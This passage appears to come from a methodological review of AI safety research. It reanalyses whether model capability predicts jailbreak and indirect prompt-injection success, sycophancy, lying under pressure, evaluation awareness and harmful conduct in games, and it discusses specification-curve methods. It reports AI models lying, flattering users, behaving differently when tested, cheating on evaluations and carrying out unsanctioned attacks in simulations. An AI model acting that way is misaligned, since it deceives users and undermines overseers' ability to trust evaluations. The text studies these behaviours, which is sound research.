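For each target, they fit a straight line between δ and the logit of the attack success rate. The median line has a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the line predicts a success rate of about 31%. The predicted rate is about 9% for an attacker scoring 62% against a target scoring 80%, and about 68% with the scores reversed. If this fit holds, the correlation between capability and attack success depends on the attacker's strength, because a strong enough attacker would break nearly all the targets and the correlation would shrink.

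The same study found that more capable AI models are better attackers, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.84. Capability may therefore make an AI model both harder to jailbreak and more useful for jailbreaking others.

Public competitions show a weaker relation. In these competitions, people try to make AI agents break their rules, often by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI models. The researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, ran it on 19 models and found "limited correlation" between robustness and size, capability or the amount of computation used for an answer. Their evidence is a chart and comparisons between pairs of models. For example, GPT-4.5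 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored the contest. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an R² of 0.097 between robustness and scores on GPQA, the set of hard science questions. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.31 between capability and attack success. Both figures come from the same competition, so they are not independent evidence.

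*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 AI models from nine developers. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their correlation with GPQA was again −0.31 (p = 0.3).

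Both teams conclude that capability has little effect on robustness. That may be true of the AI models they tested, but the data are also consistent with a large effect. With 13 AI models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.31 runs from roughly −0.74 to +0.29, and only a correlation beyond about ±0.55 would have been statistically significant.

The trend looks clearer within the Claude family, where attacks succeeded less often as capability rose, from 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. It doesn't hold across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think that family and training recipe matter more than capability. The ranking also depends on the measure used. When they reran a fixed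 set of successful attacks on every model, Qwen3 VL was the most vulnerable at 53%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45%.

The newest result on size comes from a much smaller study. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven open AI models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success (p = 0.12) and concluded that size does not predict robustness. That conclusion is too strong, because with seven AI models a Spearman correlation has to reach nearly ±0.8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a strong relation.

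Their results also depend on the judge, which is itself an AI model. They counted an answer as a success if the judge labelled it harmful or partly harmful. The correlation can be recalculated from their results table using other criteria. With a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, it is −0.63, almost the same, although Niloy and Rahaman warn that this rule mistakes many refusals for successes. If only fully harmful answers count, it is +0.32, but success rates are then only 0.4% to 8.8%, so the positive sign means little by itself. The judge, Phi-4, is also the largest of the seven AI models tested, so it graded its own answers.

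Very small AI models can look safe because they are incompetent. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested prompt injection on Qwen agents of different sizes and found no steady trend with size. Only 0.1% of attacks succeeded against the smallest agent, which had 0.6 billion parameters, but it also completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks. A study that includes such AI models will tend to find that risk rises with size.

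Success rates also don't measure how much harm a successful jailbreak does. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that jailbreaking makes weaker Claude models noticeably worse at answering questions but has little effect on stronger ones. Two AI models with the same attack success rate can therefore give harmful help of different quality.

There is little evidence on how reasoning affects robustness. In the 2025 competition, turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference for o3-mini. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Kimi K2 worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. Little besides the reasoning changes in these comparisons, but each involves a single AI model.

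Release date has even less support. A plot in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* shows little progress in robustness over time. AISI, however, needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. It attributes such differences mostly to the effort developers put into their defences, and saw much less progress for other kinds of request.

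### Sycophancy

The claim that sycophancy grows with model size dates to 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues used AI models to write test questions that year and found that larger language models more often repeat the user's preferred answer. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured the same tendency in a different set of AI models and found a correlation of +0.67, which supports the claim for capability and compute.

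Most later studies found the reverse. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) pressured AI models over several turns of conversation, using debates, questions with a false premise and unethical requests. Larger AI models changed their position later and less often. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared several model families and found that larger AI models are less likely to abandon a correct answer because the user holds a wrong opinion. But when they do abandon it, they tend to be more confident in the new answer than smaller models are.

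The direction may have changed because researchers changed what they measure. An AI model can repeat a user's preferred answer without knowing the subject. It only has to guess what the user wants to hear, and larger models may be better at guessing. Many of the later tests use questions with a correct answer. A model that knows the answer well has more reason to keep it, so these tests partly measure knowledge, as the static tests of robustness do.

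Small AI models also change their answers erratically, so a simple count can overstate their sycophancy. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study using medical questions, corrects for this with an adjusted score, which makes the most difference for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. After this correction, sycophancy still falls clearly in the Qwen 3 family as size increases from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The trend is weaker in Llama 3. The 1-billion-parameter version is extremely sycophantic, but the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions are still more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size.

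*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports the largest coefficient. It had small vision-language models (AI models that take both images and text) score pictures of fantasy characters, and found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size (p = 0.002). That p-value implies a sample of only six models. The paper treats sycophancy as giving scores that the picture does not justify, which is quite different from agreeing with a user's opinion. A second measure, of inflated scores, had a correlation of −0.74, which was not significant (p = 0.09).

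*How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) also tested vision-language models and found that total sycophancy rose with model size in most of them. One of the two types of sycophancy in that total did not rise steadily, so the result depends on whether the analyst combines the two types. Deference to authority mostly fell with size.

Size is hard to separate from training in these comparisons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance to sycophancy grows roughly with the logarithm of size in five Qwen models, and the published values give a correlation of 0.93. But the two largest models belong to the oldest of three generations, and of the two models with 4 billion parameters, the newer has about half the resistance score of the older (6.42 against 13.09). The apparent effect of size could therefore partly be an effect of generation.

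*SyPS* (2026) measured how much an AI model's answers shift when a prompt contains social cues that invite agreement. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, shifted least, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied so widely that *SyPS* advises against using size as a substitute for testing.

The one clear result in favour of reasoning comes from the study of multi-turn dialogues, where reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini resisted pressure better than the other models in all three scenarios. The reasoning models also differ from the others in developer, age and training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

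### Deception and other misbehaviour

Lying has the clearest reported correlate in this group. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first ask an AI model a question while giving it a reason to lie, such as a role that would benefit from a false statement. They then ask the same question several times without pressure to find out what the model believes. They count the answer given under pressure as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, so honest mistakes are excluded.

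Across 27 AI models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of −0.60 with honesty (+0.60 with lying) and 0.87 with accuracy. If the 27 models were independent data points, the honesty result would have a p-value of about 0.001, which would make it one of the strongest in the literature.

Part of the correlation between larger AI models and lower honesty scores may come from how MASK calculates the score, which is the share of all questions on which the model does not lie. A model counts as not lying if it answers evasively or has no consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, which gives them more opportunities to lie.

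Suppose a small AI model has a belief on 40% of the questions and lies about half of those. It lies on 20% of all questions, so it scores 80% for honesty. A large AI model has a belief on 90% of the questions and lies about a third of those, which is 30% of all questions, so it scores 70%. The large model looks less honest even though it lies less often when it has a belief. An analyst could defend measuring lies as a share of all questions or only of those where the model has a belief, and the two measures could give different correlations.

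Models with low honesty scores are not necessarily skilled at deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 vision-language models play the impostor in a social deduction game, where the impostor wins by deceiving the other players. Their MASK honesty scores were almost unrelated to how often they won (r = −0.16, p = 0.61). With only 12 models, this is weak evidence either way, but it is a reason not to combine the tendency to lie and the ability to deceive into a single measure of risk.

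MACHIAVELLI, the set of adventure games in *Safetywashing*, covers a broader range of misconduct. Capability correlates with harmful conduct (+0.50), power-seeking (+0.46) and ethical violations (+0.53). Ren and colleagues note that the scores vary little between AI models, so a large gain in capability goes with only a small change in behaviour. *PropensityBench* found almost no relation, but it measured a different trait and a different behaviour from *Safetywashing*, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

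Evaluation awareness could let an AI model behave well only while someone is testing it, though recognizing a test is not itself misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness increases predictably with size across 15 AI models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The analysis excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

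A year later, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such regularity within families, including Qwen. The study trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize evaluations. It scored the probe by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen 2.5, the score rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Whether awareness grows with size seems to depend a good deal on which families the analyst includes.

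Most evidence on the newest AI models comes from comparing models from the same developer. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This comparison is consistent with misbehaviour rising with capability, but the models also differ in release date and training. In July, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

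### Which claims a curve could test

A specification curve analysis requires measurements of the trait and the risk for every AI model, and varying the judge also requires the models' answers. Niloy and Rahaman come closest to supplying this. They report each AI model's results under three scoring rules, publish their code and prompts, and offer the answers on request. Ren and colleagues report every capability score and link to their code, and anyone can download the AI models and rerun the tests. Panfilov and colleagues publish their code and report the success rate for every pairing of attacker and target.

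The competitions are harder to reanalyse. Both publications chart an attack success rate for each AI model, so an analyst can vary the trait or the selection of AI models. But the organisers keep most of the attacks private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot apply a different judge. Most of the sycophancy studies present their results as charts or trends without a coefficient, so an analyst would have to read values off the charts or repeat the tests.

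In the table, a positive correlation means that the risk rises with the trait.

| Reported claim | AI models | Size of the relation | Contrary or complicating result | Data per AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreaking and prompt injection** | | | | |
| More capable AI models fail fewer static tests (Ren and colleagues) | 26 from 8 developers | Spearman −0.46 to −0.82 | The tests largely measure capability | Capability scores printed; code public |
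| Jailbreaks succeed more often against more capable AI models (Ren and colleagues) | 26 from 8 developers | Spearman +0.28 to +0.43 | Panfilov and colleagues find the opposite | As above |
| Jailbreaks succeed less often against more capable AI models (Panfilov and colleagues) | 29 from 5 open families and several closed ones | R² = 0.83 | Leaves out four Llama models; depends on the attacker | Code public; rates shown for each pairing |
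| Capability has little to do with robustness (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*; AISI) | 19 | R² = 0.097, or about −0.31 | One competition behind both publications | Rates charted; attacks private |
| The same, in a later competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | 13 from 9 developers | Pearson −0.31, p = 0.3 | Robustness rises with capability within Claude | Rates charted; most attacks private |
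| Size does not predict jailbreak success (Niloy and Rahaman) | 7 from 5 developers | Spearman −0.64, p = 0.12 | +0.32 if only fully harmful answers count | Full table; code and prompts public |
| Reasoning reduces prompt injection (Dziemian and colleagues) | Kimi K2 with and without reasoning | 30% against 35% success | Almost no effect of longer reasoning in o3-mini | Rates printed |
| **Sycophancy** | | | | |
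| Sycophancy rises with capability and compute (Ren and colleagues) | 26 from 8 developers | Spearman +0.67 | Most later studies find a fall with size | Capability scores printed; code public |
| Sycophancy falls with size in small vision-language models (*SycoPhantasy*) | 6 | Pearson −0.96, p = 0.002 | Total sycophancy rises in most of those in *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* | Charted |
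| Sycophancy falls with size within Qwen (*Perturbation Probing*) | 5 from 1 family | Pearson −0.93 with log size | The larger AI models are also the older ones | Printed |
| Sycophancy on medical questions falls with size (*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*) | Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families | No coefficient | Weaker trend in Llama 3 | Charted |
| Reasoning models are less sycophantic (*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*) | Several families | No coefficient | They also differ in age and training | Some scores printed |
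| **Misbehaviour** | | | | |
| Lying under pressure rises with compute (*The MASK Benchmark*) | 27 from 5 families | Spearman +0.60 | Larger AI models have more beliefs to contradict | Charted; public test set |
| Harmful conduct in games rises with capability (Ren and colleagues) | 26 from 8 developers | Spearman +0.46 to +0.53 | Almost no relation in *PropensityBench* | Capability scores printed; code public |
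| Evaluation awareness grows with size (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*) | 15 from 4 families | Regular increase | No steady trend in Qwen 2.5 and a fall in Gemma 2 | AI models downloadable; contrary values printed |

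## Deciding which specifications belong in the set

The claim "more capable AI models are harder to jailbreak" can mean at least three things. Developers with more capable AI models may also have more robust ones. The more capable of two models in the same family may be more robust. Or raising an AI model's capability may itself make it more robust. A curve that mixes these questions can show a wide spread of estimates even if each question has a clear answer, so an analyst has to pick one before listing any specifications.

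### From a claim to an estimand

*Visualizing vastness* puts the choice of a target estimand at the start of the analysis. For a claim about jailbreaks, the estimand has to state which AI models it covers, what counts as capability and as a successful attack, how large a difference in capability it considers, and what stays the same when capability differs. Let C be an AI model's capability score and Y its attack success rate. The simplest estimand is

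E[Y | C = c + 10] − E[Y | C = c],

the difference in average attack success between AI models whose scores are ten points apart. It describes AI models as they are, including everything else that differs between them. That is enough for someone who only wants to know which new AI models to test first. Asking what would happen if a developer raised capability needs a different estimand,

E[Y(c + 10) − Y(c)],

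where Y(c) is the attack success rate that an AI model would have if its developer had brought its capability to c. Each AI model has only one capability score, so no table contains both values. The definition is also incomplete until it says how the developer raises capability, because a larger training run and longer reasoning could affect jailbreaks differently.

Each question has a different answer for the six invented AI models. Each slope below is the change in attack success, in percentage points, per additional point of capability. Each family counts as one developer.

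| Question | What the regression compares | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| How does attack success differ between AI models of different capability? | all six AI models | −0.50 |
| Do developers with more capable AI models have more robust ones? | the averages of the three developers | +0.13 |
| Is the more capable sibling more robust? | Herons with Herons, Plovers with Plovers | −0.63 |
| Would raising capability change robustness? | all six AI models, adjusted for release year | +1.12 |

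The last slope is statistically significant (p = 0.01) but very sensitive to small changes in the data. Capability and release year have a correlation of 0.97 in this table, so the regression can barely separate their effects. If Wren had been released in 2026 instead of 2025, the slope would be −0.10.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, point out that researchers often state their questions ambiguously and may switch between estimands without noticing. The estimand then becomes another researcher degree of freedom. It also depends on which AI models are included. For example, an analyst who drops every reasoning model is estimating something about the remaining models, which may not hold for the full set. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, works out the estimands of regressions that use slightly different samples, and proposes a "robustness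 radius" to measure how far the robustness checks' estimands are from the main analysis's estimand.

### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Once the estimand is clear, the analyst can ask whether the options at each choice are interchangeable. In *A Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) look for three kinds of difference between options before sorting the decisions into types. One option may measure the trait better, estimate a different effect, or give a more precise estimate, for instance because it keeps more of the data.

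In a type E decision (E for equivalence), none of these differences matters in practice, so the choice is arbitrary and all the options belong in the set. Suppose one analyst drops AI models with more than 10% unreadable answers and another drops those with more than 15%. If the two rules keep 18 and 19 of the 20 AI models, neither is clearly better, but if they keep 9 and 19, they are not equivalent, because the smaller sample gives much less precise estimates.

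In a type N decision (non-equivalence), some options are clearly better than others, and the analyst leaves the worse ones out of the set. Parameter count, for example, is a poor measure of capability, since a small AI model can be more capable than a much larger one. An analyst who cares about size itself should test it as a separate claim.

In a Type U (uncertainty) decision, the options may well give different answers, but nobody knows which is right. One example is whether to analyze reasoning AI models together with the others, since there is little evidence on how reasoning affects jailbreaks. Del Giudice and Gangestad advise against mixing such options. The analyst should run a separate curve for each option and treat the comparison as exploratory.

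Wrongly treating a few choices as arbitrary can fill the set with unsound specifications. If an analyst does this with five two-way choices, each with only one sound option, 31 of the 32 specifications contain at least one unsound option. The median of the curve is then weak evidence about the effect.

### Good and bad controls

Whether a control variable improves an estimate depends on what causes what. A confounder affects both the trait and the outcome, so leaving it out biases the estimate of a causal effect. Release date likely stands in for several confounders, because capability and safety training have probably both advanced over time.

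A mediator lies on the causal path from the trait to the outcome. Refusal training, which teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests, may mediate the effect of capability. A developer might give a more capable AI model more refusal training because its misuse would be more dangerous, or a more capable AI model might learn more from the same amount. In either case, a regression that omits refusal training estimates the total effect of capability, while one that controls for it estimates the direct effect, meaning the effect through other routes. Both are legitimate estimands, but they don't belong in the same curve.

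The causation could also run the other way. If refusal training generally makes models somewhat less capable, as training on human feedback did with InstructGPT, then refusal training is a confounder and the regression should include it. Without better evidence, whether to include it is a type U decision.

A collider is an effect of both the trait and the outcome, or of their causes. Adjusting for one can create an association where none exists. LMArena scores might be a collider, because voters may reward an AI model both for being capable and for refusing less. Among AI models with the same score, the less capable ones would then tend to refuse less. If refusing less also makes them easier to jailbreak, capability would appear to protect against jailbreaks even if it had no effect.

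Selection can cause the same problem without any control variable. If developers held back AI models that are both highly capable and easy to jailbreak, an analysis of the released models would make capability look more protective than it is.

Developer fixed effects give each developer its own baseline, so the regression compares only AI models from the same developer. This removes lasting differences between developers, such as how much they spend on safety, which makes the regression attractive for the causal question. But an analyst can't use it to find out whether developers with more capable AI models have more robust ones. In the invented table, Wren is its developer's only AI model, so it stops contributing to the slope, which changes from −0.50 to −0.63.

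Del Giudice and Gangestad show what happens when an analyst ignores these distinctions. They simulated 300 people in whom inflammation increases depression, with a standardized effect of 0.20. Inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so fatigue is a collider. They first combined every option mechanically, and the 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four treatments of outliers produced 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant.

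They then kept only the options they could justify. Since a real analyst might not know whether fatigue was a collider or a mediator, they made two curves of six specifications each. Without fatigue as a control variable, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. These estimates were below 0.20 mainly because the simulated measures of inflammation were imperfect. With fatigue as a control variable, the estimates ranged from −0.04 to 0.01.

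A real analyst would still have to choose between the two curves, and could not use the data to do so because both causal accounts fit them equally well. But the analyst would at least know that the conclusion depends on the role of fatigue. The lower panel of the large curve also showed that the sign depended on fatigue, so a careful reader of the whole figure could have avoided being misled by the median.

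### Seventy-two specifications for one claim

An analyst might ask the causal question of whether raising an AI model's capability would change its attack success rate. If the analyst has already chosen the attack, the number of attempts and the judge, and will report a regression slope, four choices remain.

| Analytic choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Capability | MMLU-Pro score; average of twelve rescaled benchmark scores; first principal component of the same twelve |
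| AI models | all; only those with at least 90% readable answers; only those without reasoning; only the newest from each developer |
| Scale of attack success | percentage; logit |
| Control variables | none; release date; release date and developer |

This gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 72 specifications. The control variables exclude refusal training because the question is about the total effect. Many of the 72 still don't belong in the set.

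| Specifications removed | Number | Reason | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control variables | 24 | Credit capability with whatever else improved over time | 48 |
| Average of twelve benchmarks | 16 | Nearly the same as the principal component | 32 |
| Newest AI model from each developer | 8 | Compare developers with each other | 24 |
| Only AI models without reasoning | 8 | Concern a narrower group of AI models | 16 |

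Four of the eight specifications with one AI model per developer would fail anyway because they also control for developer, which gives each model its own baseline and leaves nothing to compare.

The average and the principal component are redundant only if they rank and space the AI models almost identically, which the analyst can check by correlating the two columns. MMLU-Pro is harder to judge, because a composite of several benchmarks usually measures general capability better than any one of them. In *Safetywashing*, the principal component captured 70.8% of the variance in twelve benchmarks, so a typical benchmark had a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. If the rest of a benchmark's variation is unrelated to jailbreaks, using that benchmark alone would shrink a correlation of −0.50 to about −0.42. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in a correlation calculated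 from twenty AI models. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude only options that are "unambiguously inferior", and MMLU-Pro is not, so it belongs in the set.

On the percentage scale, a fall from 52% to 42% is the same size as a fall from 12% to 2%, but on the logit scale the second fall is almost five times as large. The choice of scale hardly matters for rates in the middle of the range. In the invented table, switching to logits changes the correlation only from −0.76 to −0.77. If most rates are below 10%, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the two scales can give different results, so the analyst should decide which kind of change matters and use only the scale that measures it.

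A rate of 0% has no logit, so analysts commonly add half a success and half a failure to every AI model's count. The slopes also come out in different units. To plot them on the same axis, the analyst has to convert them to a common quantity, such as the predicted difference in attack success between AI models at the 25th and 75th percentiles of capability.

Of the 16 remaining specifications, eight adjust only for release date and eight adjust for both release date and developer. Adjusting for developer removes some confounding but leaves only comparisons between models from the same developer. It is hard to say in advance which version comes closer to the causal effect, so the analyst should follow Del Giudice and Gangestad and draw a separate curve for each group of eight. The curve that adjusts for developer needs a good number of AI models. With the six invented ones, each of its regressions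 would estimate five numbers from at most six rows.

Some of the removed specifications are useful for other questions. The 24 without control variables describe how attack success differs across AI models as they are, so they could form a separate curve for someone deciding which models to test. Those limited to AI models without reasoning could also have their own curve.

### Fixing the list before seeing the results

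An analyst who has seen a specification's estimate can easily find a good reason to remove it. Rohrer and colleagues warn that, without preregistration, researchers may call options equivalent or not depending on whether those options support the result they want. The analyst should therefore register the estimand, the full grid, every removal with its reason, and the summary measure for the joint test before running the attacks.

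The analyst can safely run some checks before choosing the specifications, as long as the attack success rates stay hidden. The analyst can correlate the capability measures with each other, count the AI models that each rule keeps, and check how closely capability follows release date. Del Giudice and Gangestad allow such checks even after data collection, because choosing measures by how well they agree with each other does not normally inflate their association with the outcome.

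Many safety results are already public, so preregistration may come too late. Orben notes in *Improving Transparency* that large surveys have the same problem, because researchers cannot prove that they had not already looked at the data. Preregistration also doesn't prevent slanted choices. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) point out in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that a sceptic can preregister an analysis with so many overlapping control variables that it is unlikely to find anything.

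Their remedy is to include the other side's choices. Bryan had reported that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout, and another team had failed to replicate this. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed that team's data, first with 270 specifications they considered reasonable, then with 930 more based on the other team's choices that they considered less defensible. Both curves supported the original finding. The journal later attached a correction to the article, so the procedure is a safer guide than the exact results.

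The same approach could work for the disagreement over jailbreaks between Ren and colleagues, on one side, and Panfilov and colleagues, on the other. An analyst who sides with one team could start with the specifications that seem best, then add the other team's capability measure, attacks and selection of AI models.

### Do mixed questions exaggerate uncertainty?

The main objection to large sets is that they combine different questions, which makes each answer look less certain than it is. Researchers in several fields have argued over this.

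In 2019 Orben and Przybylski ran specification curves on surveys covering 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Digital technology use was associated with lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. Orben thinks this is probably too small to justify a change in policy. In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reran the method on the same surveys, but separated social media from television and girls from boys, and removed possible mediators from the control variables. According to Rohrer and colleagues, this reanalysis showed a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

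The objection looks justified here. Semken and Rossell found that social media use was associated with lower well-being when teenagers rated themselves but with higher well-being when their parents rated them, and pooling the two sets of ratings hides both associations. Del Giudice and Gangestad add that the 2019 study used more than 15,000 combinations of questionnaire items to measure well-being. They estimate a reliability of 0.14 for a single item from one 25-item questionnaire, compared with about 0.80 for the whole questionnaire. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so an association measured with one item would be less than half as strong as one measured with all 25. But Twenge and colleagues chose their categories after the 2019 results were public, and splitting the data gives more chances to find a strong association.

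Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran a much larger analysis in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*. They ran 396,360,216 regressions on data from 33 countries to see how 18 economic and political factors relate to the generosity of the welfare state. They combined 262,143 sets of control variables with seven selections of countries, three periods, six measures of generosity, four fixed-effect structures and three types of standard error. Most factors were significant in only 20% to 40% of the regressions, and almost all had both positive and negative estimates. The selection of data and the outcome measure affected the results more than the choice of control variables.

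Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist, objected that most of these regressions were unjustified. According to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she thinks combining options mechanically and then selecting regressions by fit greatly overstates uncertainty. A few thoughtful specifications would be a better test.

In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that researchers disagree about which specifications are justified. Some would test a theory of the welfare state on all wealthy democracies and others only on Western Europe, and rival measures of democracy often differ. Even the fixed effects that Auspurg recommends can increase bias. They also note that over 65% of the estimates in Auspurg's restricted set are not significant, so the association between union membership and social spending is still not robust.

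The 65% is weaker evidence than it seems. Estimates that all agree can still be insignificant if they are imprecise, and a small sample of countries would make them insignificant under any specification. The point about disagreement is stronger, and it applies directly to AI models. Researchers disagree about which models to compare and how to measure capability and risk, so a narrow set of specifications could exclude the choices that matter most. A table of AI models is also closer in size to 33 countries than to a large survey. In the same study, results on people's trust in institutions, which came from a larger sample of individuals, were more stable.

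The football dispute gives the clearest support for the objection. Twenty-nine teams analysed the same data in 2018 to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.9 to 2.9, with a median of 1.31. Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the teams had interpreted the question in at least four ways. Some teams compared red card rates directly, while others looked for discrimination, which requires comparing players who are similar in other respects, such as position.

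Auspurg and Brüderl ran 486 specifications aimed at the discrimination question. The median estimate was 1.28, close to the teams' median, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams. Part of this difference is unsurprising because all 486 specifications used the same type of regression and data preparation. The ten teams that had clearly studied discrimination are a fairer comparison, and their standard deviation was 0.10. This is less than a quarter of the spread across all the teams, so unclear questions probably caused much of the disagreement.

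A narrow curve can still be wrong. Auspurg and Brüderl themselves doubted that referees discriminated, because the data lacked important information, such as how many minutes each player had spent on the field. All 486 specifications had the same gap. Similarly, no specification can adjust for how much safety training an AI model received if its developer doesn't disclose it.

### What a multiverse is good for

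Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman urge readers not to take multiverse analysis too seriously, even though Gelman helped to introduce it and Rohrer has used specification curves to argue that birth order has little influence on personality. They find the method most useful for criticism. A critic who wants to show what else a team could have reported may include different estimands, provided the team might plausibly have chosen them. The method can persuade readers only if the results are fairly uniform and readers accept the specifications.

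They have the most doubts about using specification curve analysis to answer a research question. Type U decisions are probably common, so every researcher may end up with a different set of specifications. They also worry that readers may treat the share of specifications that agree as the probability that a result is true, although the specifications overlap and are not equally credible. They compare the method to the textbook standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), which ignores problems such as measurement error and nonresponse but is still a useful baseline.

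One reply is that a curve can be useful even if it doesn't settle the question, because it shows where the disagreement lies. Simonsohn and colleagues expected it to "facilitate" debates about specifications, not end them. In the turnout dispute, Bryan and colleagues found that the other team's exact set of control variables gave much lower estimates than any other specification, in every subset of the data they examined. That narrows a general disagreement about replication to a question about one set of control variables.

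A curve that combined the choices of Ren and colleagues with those of Panfilov and colleagues could do the same for jailbreaks. Its median would be meaningless, because the two teams' attacks measure different things. But the lower panel might show which difference between the studies changes the sign of the estimate, and researchers could then test that difference directly.

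## Choosing risk measures that can be compared

An analyst who collects attack success rates from several jailbreak studies may find many different rates for the same AI model. The analyst can include two of these rates in the same specification curve only if they estimate the same quantity about equally well, which is the same condition that applies to any other analytic choice.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The estimands, meaning the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, must be comparable, and the observed rates must be valid estimates of them. An estimand depends on what counts as a harmful answer, which requests are of interest, and the conditions the attacker works under, so changing any of these can change what the rate measures.

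Two risk measures with very different averages can be interchangeable in a specification curve, though not in a direct comparison, provided they rank and space the AI models similarly. Each specification applies the same rules to every AI model, so a rule that adds 20 points to every rate doesn't change the correlation with capability. The analyst can check for this similarity by correlating the two measures across AI models without looking at the capability scores.

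Even a high correlation between the measures is no guarantee. If capability has a correlation of r with the first measure, and the two measures have a correlation of q with each other, then capability's correlation with the second lies somewhere in the range

rq ± √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)).

With r = 0.5, the range is 0.05 to 0.84 if q = 0.89, and −0.33 to 0.98 if q = 0.65. The analyst therefore also needs a reason to think that both measures capture the same behaviour.

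### Requests

Many requests labeled harmful in public test sets are not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. AI models had answered 31% to 52% of these requests without any jailbreak. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. On such a test set, an AI model that is good at recognizing harmless requests looks unsafe because it answers them.

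Compliance rates also depend on the mix of topics. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that full compliance was most common on copyright requests, at 45.9%. Across the whole set, Llama 3.1 8B fully complied only 5.9% of the time. A rate that includes many copyright requests measures willingness to reproduce protected text more than willingness to help with weapons or fraud, so copyright requests belong in a separate curve.

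Random subsets of one benchmark are interchangeable in principle, but small ones are noisy. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) notes that most public sets have 100 to 500 harmful requests and that researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

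### Attempts

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 5% chance per try therefore becomes about 40% over ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

More attempts can also change which AI model looks safer. Suppose every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try against model A, while 8% of requests always succeed against model B and the rest never do. Model A looks safer with one try, at 5% against 8%, but less safe with ten, at 40% against 8%. One-try and ten-try rates therefore need separate curves, even if the requests and the judge are identical.

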